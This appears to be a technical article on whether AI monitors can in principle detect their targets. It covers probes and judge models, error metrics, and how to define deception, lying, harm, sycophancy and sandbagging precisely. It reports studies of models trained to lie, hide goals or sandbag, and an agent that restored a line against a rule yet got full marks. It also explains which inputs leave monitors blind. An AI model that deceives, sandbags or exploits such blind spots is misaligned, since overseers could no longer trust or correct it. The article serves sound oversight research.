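# Checking whether a monitor can in principle represent what it is supposed to detect

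## What monitors read, and three ways they can fail

AI developers watch their models with other systems, many of them much smaller than the models. A company that offers a public chatbot may run a classifier on every request to catch people who want help with a cyberattack. A company whose models write its software may use another model to check their work for sabotage. A *monitor* is any system that reads something about an AI model's work and outputs a score or a flag. The model it watches is the *monitored model*. The *target property* is what the monitor is supposed to detect, such as deception, a request for malware, or relative harm (how much worse an outcome is than what would have happened under a stated alternative).

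Developers use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave as they intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and describes the usual arrangement for AI agents, where one frontier model reviews the actions of another and the text in which that model plans them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people who respond.

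### The kinds of monitor

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recalculates the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an *activation vector*. In a large model it has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has a meaning of its own.

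A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In an example with three entries instead of thousands, an activation vector of (2, −1, 3) and weights of (0.5, 1, 0.2) give a weighted sum of 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 raises a flag. Training adjusts the weights so that the sums are high for labelled violations and low for everything else.

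A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way of getting from many sums to one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to catch cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. They took the activations from one layer in the middle of the model and, in the simplest design, averaged:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, w is the list of weights, w·xⱼ is their weighted sum, and n is the number of tokens. Their *attention probes* replace the plain average with one in which each token's share depends on the activations, so a few informative tokens can dominate the average even in a long text.

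Other monitors take text as input and compute their own activations. A common design replaces the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a *scoring head*, which is again a weighted sum. Developers then usually train the whole network along with the head. A *reward model* is normally built this way too. It gives a response a single number meant to track how good the response is, and developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. It is mainly used to supply a training signal for other models, but a low score can also serve as a flag.

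A monitor can also be a general-purpose language model. The developer writes a prompt that describes what to look for and appends the transcript, and a program extracts the verdict from the reply. Sometimes the transcript includes the *chain of thought*, the working-out that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this text offers an opportunity to catch misbehaviour early, but warn that it is an incomplete record of the reasoning behind an answer.

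The choice of monitor depends largely on cost. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model that reads text can be precise and can check an output before anyone receives it, but frequent calls add expense and delay. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the total cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Some systems therefore combine the two kinds of monitor. In one set-up from Kramár and colleagues, the probe settles the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to a language model. The system in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* likewise screens all traffic with a probe on the activations of Claude, the company's model, and sends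 suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

What a monitor can detect often depends less on its kind than on its *input access*, meaning everything it receives when it decides. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where overseers can look: internal activations, the chain of thought, actions in the outside world, and messages between AI systems. Few monitors have access to all four. A monitor may also lack information found in none of them, such as the database record that would confirm a statement, or a second run of the same request.

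### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a test set holds four violations and five clean cases. The monitor gives the violations scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the clean cases 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Where should the threshold go?

| Threshold | Violations caught | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 75% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 77.5% |
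| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 80% |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that the monitor flags. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of violations caught and the share of clean cases passed. A coin flip and a monitor that flags everything both score 50%.

*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one violation and one clean case, in which the violation has the higher score. There are 20 such pairs here. The violations at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five clean cases, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

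Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC reflects how rare violations are. If a million requests contain 100 attacks, a monitor that catches every attack at a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in a hundred marks an attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds. Even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out.

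### Three questions inside one score

Now suppose a monitor comes back from testing with a balanced accuracy of 60%. The natural response is to collect more examples and train again. Whether that can help depends on which of these questions has the answer no:

1. Does the input contain the answer?
2. Can some setting of the monitor's weights compute the answer from that input?
3. Did training find such a setting?

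An input failure can occur in a single line of a customer-service chat. A customer asks which delivery address the shop has on file, and the shop's AI assistant states one. If the address belongs to somebody else, the assistant has leaked private data, but the transcript may read exactly as it would if the address were the customer's. Xu (2026) tested a case of this kind in *The Oversight Gap*, using a coin flip to decide which of two interchangeable values belonged to the customer. All nine language models that read the transcripts scored at chance, and no monitor could have done better on that input. Deception can cause the same problem, because a false sentence may read the same whether the model was mistaken or lying.

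A form failure can occur in a monitor that should flag replies in a different language from the question, in a service where people write English or French. The monitor receives two numbers: the first is 1 if the question is in French and 0 if it is in English, and the second does the same for the reply. These numbers are enough to decide every case, but a monitor that flags a reply when a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold will still fail. An English question with an English reply gives a sum of zero, which must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold cannot be negative. A French question with an English reply must be flagged, so the first weight has to exceed the threshold. By the same reasoning, so does the second. A French question with a French reply adds both weights, so the sum exceeds the threshold and the monitor flags a good answer. No choice of weights avoids this (the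 cases are not *linearly separable*), so more labelled chats would not help. Adding a third input that is 1 only when both texts are French would fix the problem, since weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 get every case right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such limits to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1969 examined which functions particular neural architectures could and could not represent.

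Training failures are the familiar kind. A monitor trained only on bluntly worded harmful requests may miss a polite one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found this pattern in the monitors it tested. Training on reworded requests narrowed the gap but caused some more errors on harmless text. Kramár and colleagues give a clearer example. They trained an attention probe on short prompts, and it missed 87.88% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. When they included long prompts in the training, the same design missed 1.34%, so suitable weights existed and the first training run had failed to find them.

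The score alone would not have shown this. In the same tests, the averaging linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts, which makes its problem look like a slightly worse version of the attention probe's. Adding long prompts to the training data might have fixed it too. Or the averaging may be at fault, since a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt supplies only about one in 9,000 of the terms being averaged. Retraining with long prompts is one way to find out, but including them raised the cost of training the attention probe 22-fold.

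Composite scores can hide the same ambiguity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a language model rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether all the reasoning is there) and legibility (whether a person can follow it), then took the square root of the product of the two ratings. A chain rated 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility scores 2, as does a chain rated 1 for coverage and 4 for legibility. A better reader might be able to follow the first chain but could not recover the reasoning missing from the second. Xu gives a formula that can separate some of these causes by splitting a monitor's shortfall into three parts, which largely correspond to the three questions.

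### Representable, learnable, used

A monitor's *function class* is the set of all rules its design could implement under some setting of its weights. A target property is *representable* if some rule in that class computes it from the available input. Representability therefore requires both that the input contain enough information to determine the property and that the monitor's design be able to compute it from that input.

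A property that a monitor can represent may still not be *learnable*, because training may not find good weights with the available data and computing power. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. On the test data, the best of the 100 was often much better than the one they kept, so training had found better weights that the selection procedure missed.

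A high probe score shows that a property can be decoded from the monitored model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A low score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A monitor that only has to raise a flag can rely on information the model doesn't use, but a developer who wants to explain why the model acted as it did needs to know whether the model used it. A probe may also stop working sooner if it reads information the model doesn't need, because further training is less likely to preserve that information.

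### What a developer can settle before deployment

The input question is about what the monitor receives, and the form question is about what it can do with that input. Both concern the monitor's design, so a developer can examine them before collecting any labelled examples. To examine the input, the developer looks for an *indistinguishable pair*, two situations that give the monitor the same input but have different correct labels.

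One such pair is enough to rule out a perfect monitor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the reason as a short lemma. Let P(s) be what the monitor receives in situation s, and let g be the function it computes from that input, so that its output is g(P(s)). If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) for any g. Training changes g but not P, so neither more data nor a more capable monitor reading the same input can separate the pair. Training also cannot help if the answer to the form question is no, because it can only select a function from the class, and no function in the class computes the property.

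Experiments support this. Xu told the language models explicitly to check whether the stated value was the right kind of thing for the field. Average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% where the leaked value was of the wrong kind (a blood group given as a delivery address), but did not improve where the values were interchangeable (50.3% before, 49.2% after). Giving a monitor more input does repair an input failure. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers examined a model's outputs in isolation, which left weaknesses that attackers could exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addressed them with classifiers that read each response together with the conversation around it.

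A monitor that can't tell two situations apart can still be useful if that pair rarely comes up. Being able to tell them apart is necessary for judging them correctly but, as Mahran stresses, not sufficient. That ability can also be lost when the monitored model changes, so a monitor needs to be checked again on each new model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they do write. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the paper concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

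A developer first defines the target property precisely and looks for pairs of cases that differ in that property but give the monitor indistinguishable inputs. If the monitor is a probe, the developer next tests whether the activations encode the property at all. The developer then checks whether the monitor's form can express the rule. Collecting more training data, or blaming the training for a poor score, makes sense only after these checks.

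## Writing the target property down as a function

To look for indistinguishable pairs, a developer needs to know what the correct label depends on, and an instruction such as "flag deception" doesn't specify that. The developer can specify it by writing the target property as a function, with a list of *arguments*, which are the facts that determine the label, and a rule that turns those facts into a yes or a no. Any argument missing from the monitor's input is a place to look for an indistinguishable pair.

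### Three targets under the name of deception

An AI agent fixes a bug and tells the user that all the tests pass, but one test fails. A checker needs only the statement and the state of the code to establish that the statement is false. To judge whether the agent lied, it also needs the test log the agent received. If the log stopped before the failing test, the agent made an honest mistake, but if it showed the failure, the agent probably lied.

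Now suppose the agent skips the failing test and reports that every test it ran passed. The sentence is true and the agent believes it, but the user will probably conclude that the code works. Calling this deception requires a view on what the agent expected the user to conclude. So there are three functions, for a reply r:

- false(r, w) = yes, if r states something untrue in the world w
- lie(r, b) = yes, if r states something that is untrue according to the model's beliefs b
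- deceive(r, b, e) = yes, if the model expects (e) the listener to conclude from r something that is untrue according to b

None of these contains another. For example, an agent that has read an old log may believe that a test fails, say that it passes, and be right because a colleague has since fixed the code. Its statement is then both a lie and true. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept this consequence for their own target, the *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be false.

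Philosophers similarly distinguish lying from deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar must make a statement that he or she believes to be false, so nobody can lie by omission. Deception is broader. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, traditionally defines it as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver also believes to be false. For AI systems, whose intentions are open to doubt, Berger offers an alternative definition of deception as behaviour that causes or prolongs false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. A developer who adopts either definition has to add an intention or a goal to the arguments of the third function. Neither definition requires a false statement. In a US perjury case, for example, an examiner asked a Mr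 Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. Bronston answered truthfully that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, which hid the fact that he had also had personal Swiss accounts.

Berger tested whether the difference matters for *lie detectors*, which are probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. For training, Berger ran statements from a set of 6,217 short factual statements through three small open models. For testing, Berger prepared 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading answer that was not false. Berger trained and tested one version of each probe on statements alone and the other on statements presented as answers to questions.

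| Model | Probe saw | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statements alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | question and answer | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | statements alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | question and answer | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | statements alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
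| Mistral-7B | question and answer | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

With statements alone, every probe caught far more falsehoods than misleading answers. Adding the question narrowed the gap for two models and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that the probes may then have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth. But they might also have flagged some misleading answers because they don't answer the question. For example, one answer to a question about the diet of the hippopotamus is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The models were also only reading text that Berger supplied, not trying to mislead anyone. In a separate experiment, Berger told the models to deceive without lying and showed them two examples. Gemma then picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama for 67, and Mistral for 22, which is fewer than guessing would give.

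### Beliefs that the transcript shows, and beliefs that it doesn't

The model's belief is the hardest of these arguments to pin down. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a statement in a given context if at least one of three conditions holds: the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result; the model asserts the statement once the researchers remove a pressure to say the opposite; or the model did so well on some training data that it must have absorbed the statement.

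If the first test establishes the belief, they call the lie a *contextual falsehood*. An example is the agent that read about the failing test and then denied it. A monitor that sees both the log and the reply has both arguments of the lie function. All other knowing falsehoods are *introspective*, and a reader of the transcript can't label them without knowing more about the model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each deny having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained one to pursue that goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other's is honest. A monitor that reads only the visible text cannot tell such denials apart. A probe on the models' activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so an argument of the function that is missing from the text may still be available elsewhere.

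The same model can hold different beliefs in different contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier users. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. They suggest that, in the role it plays for free users, the model may not believe it has this goal. The function's argument should therefore be "what the model believes in this context".

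### The labelling problem

Whoever labels the test cases needs the value of each of the function's arguments, including the ones nobody can observe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause false beliefs to bring about some outcome. They describe three obstacles.

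The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. An observer could find out more by watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. The same doubt applies to a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice.

Role-play is another obstacle. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and gaze, as if it were writing a story. Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen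 may therefore have been sincere.

A function for lies is simpler than one for strategic deception because it leaves out the listener and the goal, but it still takes belief as an input, so the three obstacles apply to it as well. Smith and colleagues consider targeting lies instead, and argue that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch all strategic deception, since a deceiver must be able to say false things. Berger rejects this argument, and Bronston's answer is a counterexample to it if the monitor checks only the statement itself. Smith and colleagues also suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers, which might work better. If an agent skipped a test and has to say whether it ran every one, it must either admit the omission or lie.

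Labels can also come from the chain of thought, where a model sometimes states outright that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so testing a detector against these labels doesn't show whether it detects deception or only talk about deception.

Training a model to lie doesn't remove the difficulty either. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One way to check for a belief is to give the model a task that depends on it without mentioning it. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates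 the user's sentences into French. An earlier model with this training still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also trained their own models, and to check the beliefs they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. On new tasks similar to the translation one, these models acted on the user's supposed gender in 60% to 78% of cases, depending on the base model. They admit that the approach is circular, because verifying a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection, so lies that no method can detect never get into the test set.

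Even these labels are open to dispute. One of the models deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials, but 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They argue that without the example, the model may not believe it has this goal. If so, some of the "lies" were honest and the probe was right not to flag them. We can't tell from the score whether this happened or the probe missed real lies, because either would lower the AUROC.

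For most developers, the practical answer is to choose a narrower target whose inputs they can observe, such as "the reply contradicts a tool result earlier in the transcript", and to call the target that instead of "deception".

### Several kinds of lie

Even with reliable labels, deception may be too broad to be one row in a specification. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual sentences under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty. They trained probes to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. They reworded the prompts to make a probe for each of 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluff and concealment, and compared the probes on ten test sets.

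| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest/dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, selected on held-out examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each test set | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The last row probably overstates how well the specialised probes perform, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 for each test set after seeing the results, and the winner will look good partly by luck. When they chose a probe on one half of a test set and checked it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so luck is not the whole explanation. On artificial examples of a known type, though, the probe for that type ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. Scores for six of the types, including white lies and evasion, were also closely correlated. The evidence supports treating deception as several targets,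 but probably far fewer than 16.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best kind of training lie depended on the test set and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never best. In one test set, models deny knowing how to do something dangerous. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, nearly all the probes scored AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set, so they usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained on half of the set, using activations from a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half. The activations evidently do differ between honest answers and lies in this set, but the patterns the other probes had learned from ordinary lies usually gave the wrong ranking. A developer who cares about such denials needs a separate row for them.

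### Relative harm and its baseline

The arguments of relative harm lie mostly outside the conversation. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy and law: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a stated default action. For a single known case this comes to

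harm = max(0, value of the alternative outcome − value of the actual outcome)

The function therefore needs the actual outcome, the outcome under the alternative, and a rule for choosing the alternative. It also needs a measure of value, such as days of illness or money lost.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot which medicine to take, follows its advice and recovers in ten days. She would have needed fourteen days with no medicine, and six with the medicine that doctors normally prescribe. The advice shortened her recovery by four days compared with no treatment, but delayed it by four days compared with normal practice. The label therefore changes from harmless to harmful depending on the comparison, even though the reply, the patient and the recovery are the same.

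Both baselines are reasonable. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for measuring a medicine's harm, and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. If two annotators use different baselines without saying so, they will give identical cases opposite labels, and no monitor can agree with both. The choice of baseline also matters for refusals, because a refusal can't be worse than silence in any way that matters to the user, but it may be much worse than a helpful answer.

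The developer decides the rule for choosing the alternative, and once it is in the specification the monitor doesn't have to work it out. But nobody can observe what would have happened in each case under that alternative. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% live. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Outcome figures alone can't be used to tell the treatments apart, because the survival rates are equal, but in their model 10% of patients given the second treatment die when they would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills nobody.

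### How much behaviour the label takes in

A specification also needs a *scope*, the amount of behaviour the function takes as input. A single reply is enough to tell whether the model has printed a password. If a user spreads a request for malware over ten harmless-looking messages, the label depends on the whole conversation. Whether a model refuses more than 1% of harmless requests depends on its *policy*, meaning its behaviour across all the requests it might receive.

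The *two-run property* comes between the conversation and the policy. A developer defines it by comparing two executions, and computer scientists call it a 2-safety hyperproperty. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) explains that a property is k-safety if observing k finite runs can refute it. The standard example, which takes two runs to refute, is *noninterference*, the requirement that one user's secrets have no effect on what another user sees.

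*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which studies whether AI agents act on reasons they have no authority to use, gives a short argument that a single transcript can't prove a violation of a requirement that runs agree. The transcript could have come from a system that only ever produces that one run, and such a system satisfies the requirement because its only run agrees with itself. The specification must also say what changes between the runs being compared and which part of the output has to stay the same. If the comparison discards every difference, every system passes.

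In the definition Xu uses, *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they already think, is a two-run property in which the model's verdict follows the opinion the user expressed. If a claim is true and the user believes it, an honest model and a sycophantic one both call it true. They differ only when the user doubts the claim, because the honest model still calls it true and the sycophantic one calls it false. Even that false verdict, taken alone, might be an ordinary mistake.

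*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. The maths model from Cooney and colleagues does badly in English but normally in other languages, so a wrong answer in English means little until it is compared with the answer to the same question in French. Even then, a gap between the two may not be deliberate, since a model might have learned more of its maths in French. A function for sandbagging therefore needs what the model is trying to do as an input, which brings back the labelling problem. Xu lists sandbagging as a two-run property by analogy and did not test it.

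Most models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ by chance. The developer therefore has to compare how often each answer appears, which makes the target closer to a property of the policy than of two runs. Xu proves that if every answer is possible under both conditions, no finite number of runs can establish a difference with certainty.

### The table and the matched pairs

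The developer can now write one row for each target.

| Target | Arguments | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | reply; state of the world | one reply |
| Lie | reply; what the model believes in this context | one reply in its context |
| Misleading truth | reply; state of the world; model's belief; what it expects the listener to conclude | conversation |
| Relative harm | actual outcome; alternative outcome; rule for the alternative; measure of value | one reply and its consequences |
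| Sycophancy | verdict for one stated opinion; verdict for the opposite opinion | two runs |
| Sandbagging | performance under two conditions; whether the gap is deliberate | two runs |
| Excessive refusal | share of harmless requests that the model refuses | policy |

Each argument then gets a *matched pair*, two cases with different labels that differ, as far as possible, only in that argument. If changing an argument never changes the label, the argument doesn't belong in the function.

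| What differs | Label is yes | Label is no |
|---|---|---|
| The world (false statement) | The agent says all tests pass after reading a clean but outdated log; one test now fails | Same reply and log; all tests pass |
| Belief (lie) | The agent says all tests pass; its log shows a failure | Same reply and same broken code; the log stops before the failing test |
| Expected conclusion (misleading truth) | "Every test I ran passed", to a user who doesn't know that the agent skipped one | Same words, to a user who asked the agent to skip it |
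| Alternative outcome (relative harm) | Recovery in ten days; standard care would have taken six | Same advice and recovery; standard care would have taken fourteen |
| Second run (sycophancy) | The model calls a claim true for a believer and would call it false for a doubter | Same first reply; the model would also call it true for a doubter |

The pair for belief can't keep the whole transcript fixed, because the log is part of it. In one method for introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question ten times without any pressure and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. They then add a hint that points to a different answer and sample replies until they have one that sticks to the original answer and one that abandons it.

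Pairs can also reveal the label by accident. In an early version of the privacy test, Xu wrote a pair of values by hand for each of 40 fields, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. Two frontier language models judged that the transcript gave no way to tell which value was whose in any of the 40 pairs. Xu then found that the other person's value was larger or later in 25 of the 28 pairs where the comparison made sense. If either value were equally likely to be larger or later, a split that uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. A monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large numbers. Xu replaced the handwritten values with random draws and the coin flip, and three of the paper's earlier findings no longer held.

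Balancing the whole dataset also helps. For much of their training data, Hollinsworth and colleagues followed honest and deceptive answers with a question, such as whether the model had answered accurately. They included both "Yes" and "No" replies after each kind of answer. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, so a probe can't infer the label from that word alone.

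## Testing whether the monitor's input contains the answer

A developer who has listed the variables that the target property depends on can compare them with the monitor's input. By Mahran's lemma, a perfect monitor is impossible if even one pair of cases gives the monitor the same input but differs in the target property. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) also proves the converse, that a perfect monitor is possible if no such pair exists.

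Let q(s) be the monitor's input in situation s, and f(s) the correct label. A function h with h(q(s)) = f(s) for every s exists if and only if f(s) = f(s′) whenever q(s) = q(s′). The lemma gives one direction. For the other, if situations with the same input always share a label, h can be a table listing the label for each input. That table may be far too large to write down, and Huang notes that the result is about existence, not computability. Passing this test therefore doesn't settle whether a practical monitor can do the job. If the test fails, no monitor can label every situation correctly unless its input changes.

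Huang applies this to 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a suspended line once it has seen a record that the contract has ended. In one run, the agent read the end date and restored the line anyway. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it checked only that the agent had transferred the customer to a human. A program that reads the log can catch this violation, since the log contains both the record and the restoration. The program found violations in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. It could not check a slightly different rule, "never restore a line whose contract has actually ended", because the company's record might be wrong, so two runs with identical logs could need different labels.

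### Searching for a pair

The search can follow the specification line by line:

1. Write down everything that reaches the monitor at the moment it must decide, after any truncation, summarising or redaction.
2. Mark each argument of the target function whose value this input doesn't settle.
3. For each marked argument, hold the input fixed and change the argument. If the correct label changes, the two situations are a candidate pair.
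4. Check that both situations could occur in deployment.
5. Build both, pass them through the monitor's own preprocessing, and have a program compare the results.

The first step is easy to get wrong because the input, as Mahran defines it, includes every route by which a situation can affect the verdict, such as tool results, retrieved documents and a cache. It also includes any random seed, so a monitor that samples its verdicts may answer differently on the two members of a pair. But it will be right only by luck, because the seed is unrelated to the label.

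The information available to a monitor also depends on when it must decide. A monitor that has to approve an action before it happens has less information than one that reads the finished log. Suppose the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. Two runs can be identical up to the repair and differ only in whether the agent then runs the diagnostic, so no monitor can tell at the moment of the repair whether the agent will follow the rule.

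Here is the result of the search for the matched pairs in the specification:

| What differs in the pair | Final reply | Whole transcript | What would separate the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world (the test log is out of date) | same | same | running the tests again |
| Belief (the log shows the failure or stops before it) | same | different | the transcript |
| Expected conclusion (whether the user asked to skip the test) | same | different | the transcript |
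| Alternative outcome (recovery time under standard care) | same | same | nothing observable in a single case |
| Second run (the verdict for a user who doubts the claim) | same | same | running the request again with the opposite opinion |

Relative harm is the hardest to detect, because a monitor that lacks information about what would have happened otherwise can work only from averages over similar patients. The same missing information underlies a theorem by Richens and colleagues about objectives that consider only actual outcomes. For the other pairs, the developer can supply the missing input. Adding a second monitor helps only if that monitor can tell the two situations apart itself.

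If a system can be described as a finite set of states, a program can search exhaustively for runs that the monitor can't tell apart. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes how engineers use this method to find out whether a machine's sensors can reveal a hidden fault. The program runs two copies of the system side by side. Both copies must take any event the sensors can see together, but either can take a hidden event alone, so any pair of states they reach comes from two runs that look the same to the sensors. If the copies can cycle forever through pairs in which one has the fault and the other doesn't, no amount of waiting will reveal the fault. With 1,000 states there are at most a million pairs to examine, while the older method, which tracks every set of states consistent with the observations, may have to deal with up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰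 sets.

Nobody has such a description of a language model, but the workflow around an agent, with its tools, permissions and approval steps, may be simple enough to describe this way. Yin's definition also allows for delay. Two states can be indistinguishable after one observation but distinguishable after the next, which helps a monitor that can wait.

When a developer suspects missing information but can't construct a pair, the pattern of errors across several monitors can give a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from a model's chain of thought that a nudge had shifted its behaviour. Five monitors, each a combination of judge model and instructions, scored the same chains. In one setting, at least one of the five caught the influence in 88% of cases when the nudge was explicit, but in only 27% when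 it was implicit, and they mostly missed the same cases. We would expect this if the chains left out the influence, but the monitors may also share a blind spot.

### From a yes or no to a ceiling

How much an indistinguishable pair matters depends on how often it comes up. Xu takes this into account by turning the yes-or-no result into a number. Let P₀ be the distribution of the monitor's inputs over clean cases and P₁ the distribution over violations. Then for every monitor

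balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The proof takes a few lines. Let F be the set of inputs that the monitor flags. It catches a share P₁(F) of the violations and passes a share 1 − P₀(F) of the clean cases, so

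balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(F) + 1 − P₀(F)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(F) − P₀(F)]

The last bracket is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the event F, so it can't exceed TV. A monitor reaches the bound by flagging exactly the inputs that are more probable among violations than among clean cases. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because a randomized monitor's score is an average of the scores of deterministic monitors. The inequality is a classical result, as Xu says, but using it to assess monitors is new.

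Suppose a monitor has to catch agents that lie about their tests, and all it receives is whether the final message states how many tests ran. Of the honest messages, 80% give a number and 20% don't. The lies are split 50/50. Only four monitors are possible, apart from random mixtures of them:

| The monitor flags | Lies caught | Honest messages passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
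| messages with a number | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| messages without a number | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The probability of a message without a number differs by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so TV is 0.3 and the ceiling is ½ + 0.3/2 = 65%. A team that has trained such a monitor to 64% can gain at most one percentage point from more training.

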